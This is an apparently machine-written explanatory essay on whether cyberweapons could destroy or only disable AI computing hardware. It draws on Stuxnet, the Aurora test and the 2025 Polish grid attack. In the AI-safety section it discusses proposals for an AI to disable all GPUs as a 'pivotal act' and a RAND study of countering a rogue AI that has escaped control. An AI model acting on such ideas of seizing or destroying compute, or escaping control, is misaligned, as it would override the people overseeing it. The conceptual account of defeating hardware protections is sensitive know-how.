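# Whether a Cyberweapon Could Destroy GPUs and Other Computing Hardware, or Only Disable Them

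## What is the difference between disabling a computer and destroying it?

A cyberweapon is software made to damage or disable an adversary's systems. Most attacks with cyberweapons delete files or stop a service but leave the equipment unharmed, and after some days the owner has the same computers running again. A few attacks have broken machinery. The best known is Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. Some people who worry about AI have asked whether software could do the same to the computers that AI runs on.

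Most of those computers depend on the GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip first designed to draw images that now does most AI computation. People often also use the term for similar chips that Google or Amazon design for their own AI work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that few companies can make GPUs good enough for the most advanced AI models, and that large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. A company can usually restore lost software from a copy, but to replace lost GPUs it has to buy new ones from those few makers.

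### The parts of an AI server

A GPU does nothing by itself; it works inside a server. The DGX B300, a fairly typical server of this kind, holds eight of NVIDIA's GPUs. NVIDIA lists its weight as 168 kilograms and its power consumption as 14.5 kilowatts. Two host processors, which are general-purpose server chips from Intel, run the operating system and send work to the GPUs. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, and the host processors share another two terabytes. Memory is fast but loses its contents when the power goes off. The server also has storage drives that keep their contents without power, eight for working data and two for the operating system.

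Twelve power supplies turn the building's alternating current into direct current. Six can carry the full load, and the other six are there in case some fail. The voltage they deliver is still far too high for a chip, so a voltage regulator, a circuit on the board close to the processor, lowers it to roughly one volt and holds it steady as the chip's demand for power changes. Almost all of the electricity ends up as heat, which the B300's fans blow out of the case. Denser machines need liquid cooling as well. Lenovo, for instance, sells a rack-sized system built on NVIDIA's GB300 chips that is cooled partly by liquid and partly by air.

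Many of these parts contain a small computer that needs firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and runs its parts. Memory chips on the circuit boards store it. The host processors cannot start without their firmware, and the GPUs and even the power supplies have their own. The B300's service manual shows the firmware version of one power supply (NVIDIA, 2025).

The most important part of a server for remote repair is the management controller (BMC), a small separate computer with its own network port. Through it, an operator can switch the server on and off, read its sensors and use its screen from another city. The BMC needs very little to keep running. The B300, for example, will not start with fewer than three working power supplies, but its BMC remains available.

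Software controls much of this equipment, though some parts more fully than others. It fully controls what memory and storage contain. It also determines what the processors and GPUs compute and, within a range, how fast they run and how much power they draw. The user guide for the DGX B200, an earlier NVIDIA server, has one chapter on capping power and another on firmware settings. Firmware usually sets the fan speeds, and the voltage regulators on many server boards accept digital settings. The firmware chips can be rewritten because manufacturers have to send out updates. A common safeguard is secure boot, in which each stage of the start-up checks the next one's digital signature before running it. NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, a list of server configurations, includes support for secure boot among its requirements for GB300 machines.

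A protection limit is a cap on voltage, current, temperature or speed. Software with enough privileges can change some of these limits, but others are hardwired and no program can change them. Much of the disagreement over whether software can ruin a chip is about which limits are hardwired on which machine.

### A scale of damage

The simplest way to grade an attack on such a machine is by what the repair takes.

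| What brings the server back | Who does it | What the attacker did |
|---|---|---|
| A restart | An operator, usually from a distance | Disabled it |
| Reinstalled software | An operator, often from a distance | Disabled it |
| Firmware rewritten by a technician | Someone standing at the machine | Disabled it by bricking it |
| A replaced component | A technician with a spare part | Destroyed the component, or bricked it beyond practical repair |
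| A replaced machine | The manufacturer or supplier | Destroyed the machine, or bricked it beyond practical repair |

Disabling a computer stops it from working in a way that its owner can undo without replacing parts, while destroying it means physically damaging a component so that the computer won't work again until that component is replaced. "Bricking" a device, or corrupting its firmware so that it no longer starts, falls between the two. The device can recover if a technician can reach the firmware chip and write a good copy onto it. If the design leaves no practical way to do that, the owner has to buy a new device, even though the old one may be physically undamaged.

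A replaced part is weak evidence that an attack physically damaged anything. The B300's management controller, for example, sits on a plug-in module, and customers can get a new module from NVIDIA. If an attack bricked the controller, an operator might well swap the module instead of rewriting the firmware. The invoice would look the same as if the module had burned out.

"Destroyed" also means little unless one names the part. NVIDIA's list of components that B300 customers can replace themselves includes power supplies, fans, memory, drives and the management controller's module, but not GPUs, host processors or the motherboard. Lenovo is stricter still about GPUs in its own servers. *Rear B200 GPU replacement* restricts the job to technicians Lenovo has certified, and *Remove the B200 GPU baseboard* requires special service kits. An attack that burned out one fan would technically destroy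 hardware, but the loss would be minor. When people ask about destroying AI hardware, they nearly always mean the GPUs, which are the reason for buying the server.

The scale rates damage to the machine, not the loss of data stored on it. A wiper (malware that erases data or system files) may delete the only copy of a company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. That loss would be permanent and could cost more than the server, even though the server itself would only need its software reinstalled.

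If one of these machines drops off the network, the job on its GPUs halts and an engineer at home sees an alert on a dashboard. The alert is consistent with every line of the table, so she can't tell from it which one describes the machine.

If an intruder with a stolen password only shut the server down, an administrator can restart it through the management controller and then find out whose password it was. If a wiper erased the boot drives, she has to reinstall the operating system, remotely if the management controller still works and from a USB stick in the data centre if it doesn't. NVIDIA's service manual lists such a stick among the recommended tools. If the firmware that starts the host processors is corrupted, the fans spin but the screen stays black, and someone has to go to the data centre to rewrite the chip. Rewriting software or firmware can't fix a burned-out GPU, so the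 server needs a spare and a technician who knows how to fit it. If most of the boards are damaged, the operator replaces the whole 168-kilogram server.

An operator can tell a disabled computer from a destroyed one only by examining it, which usually means trying the simplest repairs first. Even a successful restart doesn't prove that the hardware is undamaged, because a damaged part can keep working for a while. NVIDIA recommends a stress test of the GPUs, processors, memory and storage after any servicing, which takes about 20 minutes. Early reports of a large attack deserve some caution for the same reason. If ten thousand servers are reported down, they could be running again within an afternoon, or they could need new hardware that takes a very long time to arrive.

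### Why the question comes up in AI safety

AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of its earliest and most pessimistic writers. His essay *AGI Ruin* appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's informal debate takes place, and is a large part of why the idea of destroying GPUs became well known there.

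Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Yudkowsky thinks that careful developers cannot avert the danger by declining to build it, because GPUs are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He writes that two years after the leading group could build something capable of destroying the world, five other groups could too. He concludes that the first group with an AGI under control would have to use it for a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to keep everyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example is "burn all GPUs".

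Yudkowsky uses the idea of burning all the world's GPUs to test other people's proposals. If someone claims to have a way of making AI safe, he asks whether it would still work on an AI strong enough to do something that large. He denies advocating the act, which he has called unrealistic, and describes it as "a mild overestimate for the rough power level of what you'd have to do". The method he imagined was nanomachines, microscopic robots that would hunt down chips across the open world, and he considered that needlessly hard to make safe. In stating the test, he writes of a system that could "shut down" all the GPUs, though a few lines earlier he had written "burn". Either would serve his purpose, provided that nobody could switch the chips back on.

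Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* calls for shutting down all the large GPU clusters, making multinational agreements to keep the work from moving elsewhere, and tracking every GPU sold. Shutting down the clusters would not require damaging the chips.

*AGI Ruin* also flatly denies that there is any "pivotal weak act", meaning an act that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out and that would still stop all other AIs. In *Pivotal Acts are easier than Alignment?*, Michael Soareverix (2024) challenged the assumption that a pivotal act takes superhuman AI. He gave the example "disable all GPUs globally" and suggested that "a sophisticated computer virus akin to Stuxnet" might do this by spreading widely and leaving GPUs "inoperable". He does not explain how the virus would reach the machines or what it would do to them once there. The post drew little response,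 with two points and four comments shown in a LessWrong index of posts on *Pivotal Acts*.

The post is not evidence that such a virus is possible, and Soareverix presents it as a question for the community to discuss. Its wording leaves unclear whether the virus would destroy GPUs or only disable them. To burn a GPU is to destroy it, but to disable one or make it inoperable could mean anything from a forced shutdown upwards. The comparison with Stuxnet suggests destruction, since Stuxnet broke machinery. Yudkowsky wants an act that prevents somebody else from destroying the world "in six months or three years", so by his standard the difference between disabling and destroying is how long the delay lasts. If reinstalling software undoes the virus, the delay lasts only until engineers have done that, but if they have to replace the chips, it lasts until new ones are made and installed. Destroying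 the chips once would still cause only a delay if the chip factories kept running.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines last resorts against an AI that has escaped control and is running on computers around the world. One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, creating an electromagnetic pulse that would strike electronics on the ground. Vermeer also distinguishes temporary disruption, which a reset fixes, from permanent damage to components. Which of the two occurs would depend on many factors, including shielding, cabling and the design of each device, and he doubts that anyone could determine the overall effect without setting off a real pulse. Even a nuclear attack might therefore only force a very large number of computers to restart.

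Governments could have the plainer motive of holding back a rival. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world in which states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, using anything from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in roughly that position. They rank possible attacks by how visible and violent they are, which gives a different order from ranking them by how hard the damage is to repair. They rank cyberattacks that make GPUs "fail more often" low, as covert sabotage, and rank deleting code higher, though a worn-out GPU needs replacing and deleted code may only need restoring from a backup.

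## How did Stuxnet break centrifuges, and what made them breakable?

Soareverix used Stuxnet as the model for a virus that takes out GPUs, a natural choice because no other case of software wrecking machinery has as full a public record. Stuxnet attacked centrifuges at Natanz, an underground plant in Iran. These centrifuges were unusually fragile, and Iran expected to lose many of them every year even without an attack.

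### The machines at Natanz

Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with a few per cent of the lighter uranium-235, and a bomb needs around 90 per cent. To raise the share, an enrichment plant feeds uranium hexafluoride gas into centrifuges. Each has a thin upright tube, the rotor, that spins very fast inside a casing. The heavier molecules collect towards the rotor wall, which leaves the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one centrifuge enriches the gas very little, the plant at Natanz connected 164 of them in a cascade and passed the gas from stage to stage.

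Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, is based on a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani trafficker A. Q. Khan stole. According to *To kill a centrifuge*, a study by Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, Iran never managed to run the IR-1 reliably but could build new ones faster than the old ones crashed, so it designed the plant to keep running while centrifuges failed. Each centrifuge had a vibration sensor, and if the vibration became dangerous, fast valves cut that centrifuge off so engineers could replace it. When too many centrifuges in one stage were cut off, the gas pressure in the others rose, and another valve released the excess gas into a dump system.

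The isolating valves had to close quickly because a centrifuge breaks violently. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013) explains that the energy of the spinning rotor turns mainly into heat, and a pulse of hot gas travels down the pipes and can destroy the neighbouring machines. The valves have milliseconds to stop it. Van Dine's *After Stuxnet* (2017) points out that this arrangement kept the centrifuges running but made the digital systems much more complicated, which gave Stuxnet's creators more to exploit.

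### The valve attack

An industrial controller is a small computer that runs physical machinery such as motors, valves or breakers. At Natanz, some controllers ran the valves and others ran the motors, and Stuxnet's creators wrote a separate attack for each type. Falliere and O Murchu, who analyzed the code for the security company Symantec, say its goal was to make the controllers work as the attacker intended and to hide the changes from the plant's operators.

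The valve attack came first and was apparently active by late 2007. It shut the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade while gas kept flowing into the remaining 54. It also kept the relief valves closed, so the pressure climbed. Before the attack began, the malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings. It then replayed them in a loop to the control room and its alarm software, so the plant appeared to be running normally.

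High pressure can damage a centrifuge because uranium hexafluoride turns solid when compressed enough. The institute calculated that at about five times normal pressure, the gas near the rotor wall would be close to solidifying. An uneven crust on the wall would unbalance the rotor, which might then ruin its bearings or hit the casing. The institute estimated that an attack could destroy up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade, or all 54 if the stage where gas enters was also affected.

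Nobody has established that Stuxnet broke centrifuges. The institute found that up to 20 per cent of the centrifuges crashed in the plant's first period of operation, which is close to the 18 per cent that 30 machines would represent, but it said incompetent operation could have caused as many crashes.

Langner and the institute also disagree about what the attackers wanted. The valve attack monitored the pressure and stopped before it rose too far. Langner takes this as evidence of restraint, because if the gas had solidified, hundreds of centrifuges would have broken at once and Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. He thinks the attackers meant to strain the rotors so that they would later fail prematurely. The institute notes that a different attack replaced this one, and concludes that the attackers wanted to destroy more machines than closing valves could. Langner's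 reading fits the code better, but the attackers may well have changed their minds between 2007 and 2009.

### The speed attack

Each centrifuge motor draws power from a frequency converter, a programmable power supply that sets the motor's speed. From 2009, a newer version of Stuxnet took over the controllers that operate these converters. About once a month it interfered with the rotors' speed, alternating between two routines. One set the converters to 1,410 hertz (turns per second) for 15 minutes. The other set them to bring the rotors almost to a standstill and then back to their normal 1,064 hertz, over 50 minutes.

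A spinning tube is under stress because its wall is always being pulled out of a straight path and into a circle. For a thin wall the stress is approximately

σ = ρv²

where ρ is the density of the metal and v is the speed at which the wall moves. The wall speed of a given rotor is proportional to its turns per second, so the stress grows with the square of the rotation rate. Going from 1,064 to 1,410 hertz multiplies it by (1,410/1,064)², or about 1.76.

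Iran often ran its machines more slowly than the design speed to reduce breakage. An official close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit Natanz, gave the figure as 1,007 hertz, and from there the factor is about 1.96. The official's figure appears in the work of Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, a report for the same institute. They put the rotor's mechanical limit at roughly 1,400 to 1,432 hertz. The square rule then gives the share of the breaking stress that the rotor carries at each speed:

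| Situation | Speed (hertz) | Stress, compared with 1,007 hertz | Share of breaking stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's reported running speed | 1,007 | 1.00 | 49–52% |
| Normal speed written in Stuxnet's code | 1,064 | 1.12 | 55–58% |
| After 15 minutes, starting from 1,007 | 1,324 | 1.73 | 85–89% |
| After 15 minutes, starting from 1,064 | 1,381 | 1.88 | 93–97% |
| Speed Stuxnet ordered | 1,410 | 1.96 | 97–101% |

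Even in normal operation, then, the rotors carried about half the stress that would tear them apart. The table includes the two middle rows because the rotors probably never reached 1,410 hertz. Albright and his co-authors calculated that 15 minutes was too short to reach that speed at the acceleration Stuxnet commanded. The strength of the metal alone therefore doesn't establish that the rotors broke.

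Vibration could also have broken the centrifuges. A long rotor shakes violently at certain speeds, and the IR-1 runs above some of them, so it must pass through them whenever it starts or stops and can break each time. Albright and colleagues add that the overspeed routine may have pushed rotors through another such speed as they accelerated. They are less sure about the slow-down routine, since a heavy rotor loses speed gradually and might have dropped by less than 200 hertz before the order to speed up again. Langner suspects that many centrifuges survived the first overspeed run, because otherwise the attackers would have had little reason to follow it with something different a month later.

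A 2021 act of sabotage at Natanz exploited the same weakness, apparently without malware. An explosion knocked out the plant's main and emergency power. According to David Albright, cited in Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, an IR-1 has to slow down in steps, with pauses to let it settle, and a sudden loss of all power can make it crash. He believed that the saboteurs cut the power to damage the centrifuges.

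Operators saw normal readings during the speed attack too, but for a simpler reason than in the valve attack. The speed attack suspended the controller's usual program, so the figures in its memory stopped updating. Rotor speed hardly varies in normal operation, so the frozen figures looked normal. Many accounts, including *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), say instead that the control room was watching a recording while the rotors flew apart, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. The malware also switched off the converters' own warnings, but it could not hide the noise. Langner thinks that experienced staff would have heard whole cascades slowing down and speeding up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

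### How many centrifuges broke?

Stuxnet is usually said to have broken about 1,000 centrifuges, a figure inferred from inspectors' counts. The number of installed centrifuges at Natanz peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. The trouble was concentrated in the plant's module A26, which had 18 cascades. Twelve of them were enriching uranium in June 2009, ten in August and only six in November. By the IAEA's February 2010 report, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, implying that they had broken. A thousand centrifuges is about six cascades, or a little over 11 per cent of the peak.

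Centrifuges at Natanz also broke without Stuxnet. Officials close to the IAEA said that failures could reach ten per cent a year, or almost 870 machines at a plant that size, so losing a thousand is not far above a bad year. But the usual failure rate doesn't explain why so many failed within a few months, mostly in one module. A batch of badly made parts might explain the location, though Albright and his co-authors wondered why such a batch would have run for so long before failing.

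The best evidence that Stuxnet was aimed at these machines is a frequency in its code, 1,064 Hz. An official from a government that follows Iran's programme had given the institute the same figure for the IR-1 in mid-2008, two years before the malware became public. However, the institute could not confirm that Natanz used either of the two makes of frequency converter that Stuxnet looks for. Iran's statements don't settle much. President Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges", while the head of the country's atomic agency said that vigilance had prevented any harm.

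Albright and his co-authors called Stuxnet "a reasonable explanation" for the damage but said that questions remained. They wrote that it failed if the goal was to destroy every centrifuge quickly, but may have succeeded for a while if the goal was to break a limited number and stay hidden. Langner, who is much more impressed by the weapon, also concedes that the 2009 problems could in theory have had another cause, because nobody has published how many controllers were infected.

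The cause of a second episode is even less clear. In November 2010 the whole plant stopped enriching for up to a week. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, speculated that Stuxnet was responsible, but Iran might equally have stopped the plant to remove the malware. The plant was hardly crippled. At the start of that month 4,816 centrifuges had been enriching, up from 3,772 at the end of the previous reporting period, and average monthly output had risen from 116 to 133 kilograms.

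### How much time did it cost Iran?

Langner estimates the setback at two years. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology and security, puts it at under three months in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) calls the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argues that the 2009 version may even have benefited Tehran on balance.

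Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. This supports the sceptics, since it means any interruption was short or partial. The same page quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who thought Stuxnet had at best temporarily slowed enrichment. A longer delay is still possible, because the stockpile might have grown even faster without Stuxnet. But nobody knows how fast, given how badly the IR-1 performed on its own, so a two-year delay is hard to support.

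An owner with many spare centrifuges and a working factory can recover from a great deal of physical destruction, which limited what any attack on Iran could achieve. By Langner's count, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 ready to install. He argues that even the sudden destruction of every operating machine would not have set Iran back by more than the two years he estimates. He also mentions a 1981 earthquake that destroyed 4,000 centrifuges in Pakistan, which went on to build a bomb anyway.

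### What the operation needed

The attackers had to know the plant in great detail. Stuxnet's code reflects which controllers ran which machines and how the cascades were laid out. If Natanz was the target, Stuxnet's creators even knew the makes of frequency converter there, which the IAEA's inspectors did not. Langner thinks they also had detailed intelligence on the valves. Slayton considers such knowledge the main expense of the operation. Much of what engineers know about running a plant is not stored on any computer, so getting it takes human spies.

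The knowledge also went out of date. Iran changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades over time, and according to Langner, any such change would have made the valve attack useless.

The attackers then needed somewhere to test the malware. Aanonsen describes years of simulation and planning, but warns that the public record of the operation depends on opaque and selective sources. According to the website phreak.fm (2026), the developers tested the malware on real centrifuges at Dimona, Israel's nuclear research site. The United States and Israel, which most accounts name as the creators, have never officially confirmed this. Still, the developers probably used some kind of test copy, because calculations would not easily show how an unpredictable rotor responds to rough handling. Such tests use up equipment, as a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet*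 (2013) pointed out: a developer who pushes an expensive machine past its limits needs a second one, and perhaps a third.

Finally, the attackers needed a way in, since the control systems at Natanz had no connection to the internet. Zero Day reports that a mole working for Dutch intelligence carried the first version inside on a USB stick. Outside engineers unknowingly brought in later versions on their laptops. The attackers had designed these versions to copy themselves from computer to computer to improve the chances of reaching Natanz, and the malware spread well beyond Iran. This made it much easier to discover, and a small Belarusian antivirus company found it in 2010.

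Stuxnet spread widely, but it attacked only where it found enough frequency converters from two particular manufacturers. It found none connected to an office computer in another country, so it had nothing to destroy there.

Slayton concludes that Stuxnet probably cost its creators more than it cost Iran, and Lindsay similarly argues that such weapons are so complex to build that attack is harder than people assume. Langner disagrees, arguing that the methods are generic and that a later attacker could reuse them without a state's resources. They are partly talking about different costs. Once Stuxnet's code was public, others could copy its techniques for taking over a controller and faking its readings, but they would still have to learn how their own target worked. Learning that costs much less when anyone can buy the machine and take it apart, as is true of many GPUs. Slayton also notes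 that Iran and Stuxnet's creators both valued Iran's nuclear programme far above anything they spent on Stuxnet, so a high price may not deter a determined government.

### A generator and a steel mill

Segal notes in *Cyber Conflict After Stuxnet* that people had used code to produce physical effects under controlled circumstances before Stuxnet. In the best-known experiment, the Aurora generator test of March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory showed for the US Department of Homeland Security that software could break a machine.

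The engineers connected a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator to an electricity grid. A generator has to turn in step with the grid's alternating current, and if it connects out of step, the grid abruptly forces its heavy rotor into step. The engineers used software to make the generator's breaker disconnect it and reconnect it out of step, which ruined the generator within minutes. In the video of the test, which CNN broadcast that September, the machine lurches and pours out smoke.

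The test damaged the generator through the breaker controls that are meant to protect it. Utilities can guard against this with equipment that blocks a machine from reconnecting when it has fallen out of step with the grid. The test proved that the damage was physically possible, but the engineers had chosen the machine and had free access to it, so the test did not show how often an outsider could do the same to a working power station.

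The steel mill attack was real, but almost no details of it have been published. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) described it in a few paragraphs of its 2014 annual report. The attackers used deceptive emails to get into the mill's office network, and from there they got into the production network. More and more control components failed, until the operators could no longer shut down a blast furnace in the normal way. The BSI reported massive damage to the plant and said the attackers had detailed knowledge of industrial control systems.

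The original account did not name the mill, the date, the malware or the cost, and later discussions of the case mostly rely on the same few paragraphs. Those paragraphs don't establish that anyone meant to damage the furnace. The attackers may have been exploring or stealing information and broken more than they intended. The case is good evidence that an intrusion can end in physical damage, but it helps little in judging how hard it would be to cause such damage on purpose.

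### Three conditions for physical damage

In all three cases, the machine contained or could draw on enough energy to wreck itself, software controlled that energy, and software could defeat or deceive the protection.

The energy that broke the equipment came from the plant, whereas bricking an industrial device needs no such energy. The rotors at Natanz were already at half their breaking stress, the generator in Idaho had a power grid pulling on it, and a blast furnace holds molten iron. Control Global's *Unlearned lessons from Stuxnet* (2025) similarly describes Stuxnet as an attack that manipulated physics and used the network only to reach the controllers.

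An attacker can break a machine through its controls only if they accept harmful values. Stuxnet's speed attack depended on the frequency converters accepting a command for 1,410 hertz, far above anything the plant needed. If the converters had had a hardwired ceiling of 1,100 hertz, the overspeed routine could have raised the stress by only about 19 per cent from its level at Iran's running speed of 1,007 hertz. The slow-down routine would still have worked, because no simple limit can exclude dangerous commands that are also necessary, and a plant has to be able to stop its own centrifuges.

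The protection systems at Natanz only partly failed. The valve attack used the protective valves and fed false readings to the people and programs that might have intervened. The speed attack suppressed the converters' warnings but did not interfere with the vibration sensors, the isolating valves or the dump system. Symantec told the institute that it had found nothing in the code that would stop the plant from emptying its centrifuges of gas in an emergency. These systems may have saved many of the centrifuges, although if Langner is right that the attackers deliberately held back, they were not trying to destroy those machines anyway.

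## What happened to the devices that firmware attacks "bricked"?

Attackers have bricked industrial controllers, satellite modems and home routers. In one case they disabled about 600,000 routers within three days. Bricking a device does not require the energy that wrecked machines at Natanz.

There is little evidence that firmware attacks physically damaged the devices they "bricked", although news reports tend to call such devices destroyed or damaged beyond repair. At least one owner replaced thousands of devices that it said a reset would have fixed.

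### Why a bricked device does not start

When a processor first receives power, its working memory is empty, so it starts by reading instructions from a fixed place in the firmware chip. Those instructions prepare the memory, check some of the other parts and load the next, larger piece of software. If the instructions are missing or garbled, the later software never loads, even if it is undamaged.

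A processor stops when it meets an instruction it doesn't recognise, and many devices then restart automatically. After the restart, the processor reads the same bad instruction and stops again. Semiconductor Engineering's *Learnings From The Polish Energy Sector Attacks* describes controllers that were stuck in this loop indefinitely, unable to operate.

The usual remedy for bad firmware is an update, but the program that installs updates is normally part of the firmware. Once an attacker has corrupted that program, the device can't accept a good copy of the firmware over the network, even from its manufacturer. Some devices keep a small recovery program in a part of memory that updates never overwrite. On others, a technician has to attach a cable to the circuit board, or unsolder the firmware chip and rewrite it separately. Manufacturers sometimes disable the connector for that cable to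 keep intruders out, which also makes repairs harder.

The silicon usually survives because nothing unusual happens to it. A firmware chip stores data as small electric charges, and every ordinary update erases and rewrites them. The chip can take thousands of rewrites, and a malicious one wears it no more than a legitimate one. The processor, meanwhile, is running bad instructions at its normal voltage and temperature. (Attacks that change the voltage are another matter.)

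The chip may also hold data unique to the device, such as calibration figures or the keys that identify it to a network, that the manufacturer's standard copy of the firmware can't restore. Many processors also contain eFuses, tiny links that the device burns out to record a setting permanently. Semiconductor Engineering advises hardware designers to consider how an attacker could abuse irreversible features like these. It discusses an attack on Poland's energy sector, but nothing published about that attack suggests that the attackers abused such features.

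### The attack on Poland's energy sector

On 29 December 2025, in snow and freezing weather, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The fullest account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, one of the country's national teams for computer security incidents. The report compares the attacks to arson, and CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes them as the first purely destructive cyberattack on Poland's energy sector.

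At the farms, the attackers targeted the substation that connects each farm to the grid. These substations are unstaffed, and the grid operator monitors and controls them through a remote terminal unit (RTU), an industrial controller that sends readings and receives commands.

Every substation had a firewall that also let engineers log in over the internet with only a password. CERT Polska says companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at many sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to several farms. Many of the devices behind the firewalls still had their default passwords. Mikronika, a Polish company that made some of them, told SecurityWeek that it had seen no sign that the attackers had used a previously unknown flaw.

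Most of the farms had Hitachi RTUs, which the attackers then loaded with corrupted firmware that made them restart endlessly. They erased the files on Mikronika's RTUs instead. In two cases they deleted system files from protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate them, and the relays shut down and would not restart. They also ran a wiper on the workstations that display the state of a substation.

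Each farm also had small Moxa converters that connect older equipment to the network. The attackers reset these and then changed their passwords and addresses to lock the owners out, but the converters still worked.

Part of the attack was automated. CERT Polska found that it moved through the devices in order of network address and, if it failed on one, went no further in that part of the network. Where the installer had set a different password on a workstation, the attackers tried to break it, failed, and left the machine undamaged.

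A better defence for the RTUs existed, but it might not have stopped the attack. Newer versions of Hitachi's firmware could check an update's digital signature before installing it, but the owners had to switch this check on, and none of them had. Semiconductor Engineering says the check could have prevented the attack. But CERT Polska points to a known flaw that would have let the attackers bypass it. Hitachi had fixed the flaw only in a later version than any the farms were running.

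The corrupted firmware had a version number that none of the farms used, so the attackers had probably obtained the original elsewhere and corrupted it before the attack. The RTUs were commercial products, so an attacker could study their firmware without visiting a wind farm.

The farms kept generating electricity throughout, although the grid operators lost their readings and remote control. SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid* explains that most industrial equipment carries on as it was when it loses contact. Bricking a controller may also protect the machinery behind it, because the attacker can no longer use that controller to send a dangerous command.

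CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but says the national grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped at once. But Dragos, an American industrial security firm that helped investigate, believes a sudden loss of that much power could have disturbed the grid's frequency and set off failures elsewhere, according to Zero Day's *Attack Against Poland's Grid Disrupted Communication Devices at About 30 Sites*.

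Dragos also thinks the operation was rushed and opportunistic. That is consistent with attackers damaging whatever they could reach, although CERT Polska found that they had been changing settings on farm workstations three weeks earlier. The attackers' identity is disputed. Dragos and the security company ESET suspected Sandworm, a group within Russian military intelligence, while CERT Polska linked the attack to a different group, known mainly for spying. A formal attribution to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026 favours CERT Polska's view.

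### The heating plants

At the large heating plant, the attackers stole information for months before trying to run a wiper across the network. The plant's security software detected and blocked the wiper.

The attackers had more success at a smaller plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people, where the steam turbine and water treatment system stopped at around seven in the morning. Maintenance was under way, so the staff first assumed that a contractor had made a mistake. CERT Polska took more than three months to work out what had happened, and published its findings in August in *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026).

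The attackers had halted the plant's Siemens controllers and locked them with a password. The staff reset the controllers to their factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups. They began at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network. None of the plant's customers lost heat. The reset also wiped the controllers' logs, which is part of why the investigation took so long.

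One device, a WAGO controller with a mobile data connection, never recovered. The attackers had entered the plant through it. Before leaving, they corrupted the record of how its storage was divided, so it could no longer load its software. The staff tried a factory reset, but this did not repair the record, and the controller still would not start.

CERT Polska took the controller to its laboratory, where technicians prepared to unsolder the memory chip, but they could not recover any data from it. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* says the attackers had corrupted the device so thoroughly that nobody could repair it, which goes a little further than the evidence. The laboratory was looking for traces of the attackers, and CERT Polska does not describe any attempt to restore the controller by writing fresh software to the chip. The plant's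 staff had only the reset to try, so this distinction made no practical difference to them.

### Were the Polish devices beyond repair?

The claim that the attack permanently ruined equipment comes mainly from Dragos. In January 2026, The Record's *Cyberattack on Poland’s power grid hit around 30 facilities, new report says* quoted the firm as saying the attackers had "disabled key equipment beyond repair at the site". Zero Day reported that the RTUs were "inoperable and beyond repair", omitting "at the site". That omission makes a large difference because a technician at a bench with the right cable can repair much more than an engineer at a substation.

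Phil Tonkin, a senior technologist at Dragos, was more careful. He told SecurityWeek that there was now a process for repairing the RTUs, but that with some devices "there was no way to restore them in the field". He could not say what those devices did. A few days later, SecurityWeek's *Default ICS Credentials Exploited in Destructive Attack on Polish Energy Facilities* reported that, according to Dragos, the RTUs were eventually recovered but some other, unspecified devices were not.

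CERT Polska's account explains how each make of device at the farms failed, and every failure it describes is in stored data or settings. None of the attackers' actions would have overheated a component or put too much voltage through it. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reprints an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which warns that devices can be "permanently damaged" if they don't verify their firmware. But CISA took that warning from CERT Polska's report and offers no separate evidence of burned-out parts.

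The owners most likely got the RTUs running again, probably by reflashing them with good firmware, and replaced some of the other equipment. The protection relays would not restart, so they may have been among the devices replaced, but neither Dragos nor CERT Polska has confirmed this. Nobody has published a count of how many devices the owners reflashed and how many they threw away.

### Earlier attacks

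Attackers had been corrupting firmware for almost three decades before the attack in Poland, sometimes on a much larger scale.

| Attack | Number hit | Range of models | What the attackers damaged | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIH virus, 1998 | No reliable count | Windows PCs, but firmware damage only on some motherboards | Data on the hard drive and in the firmware chip | Restore the data; rewrite or replace the chip |
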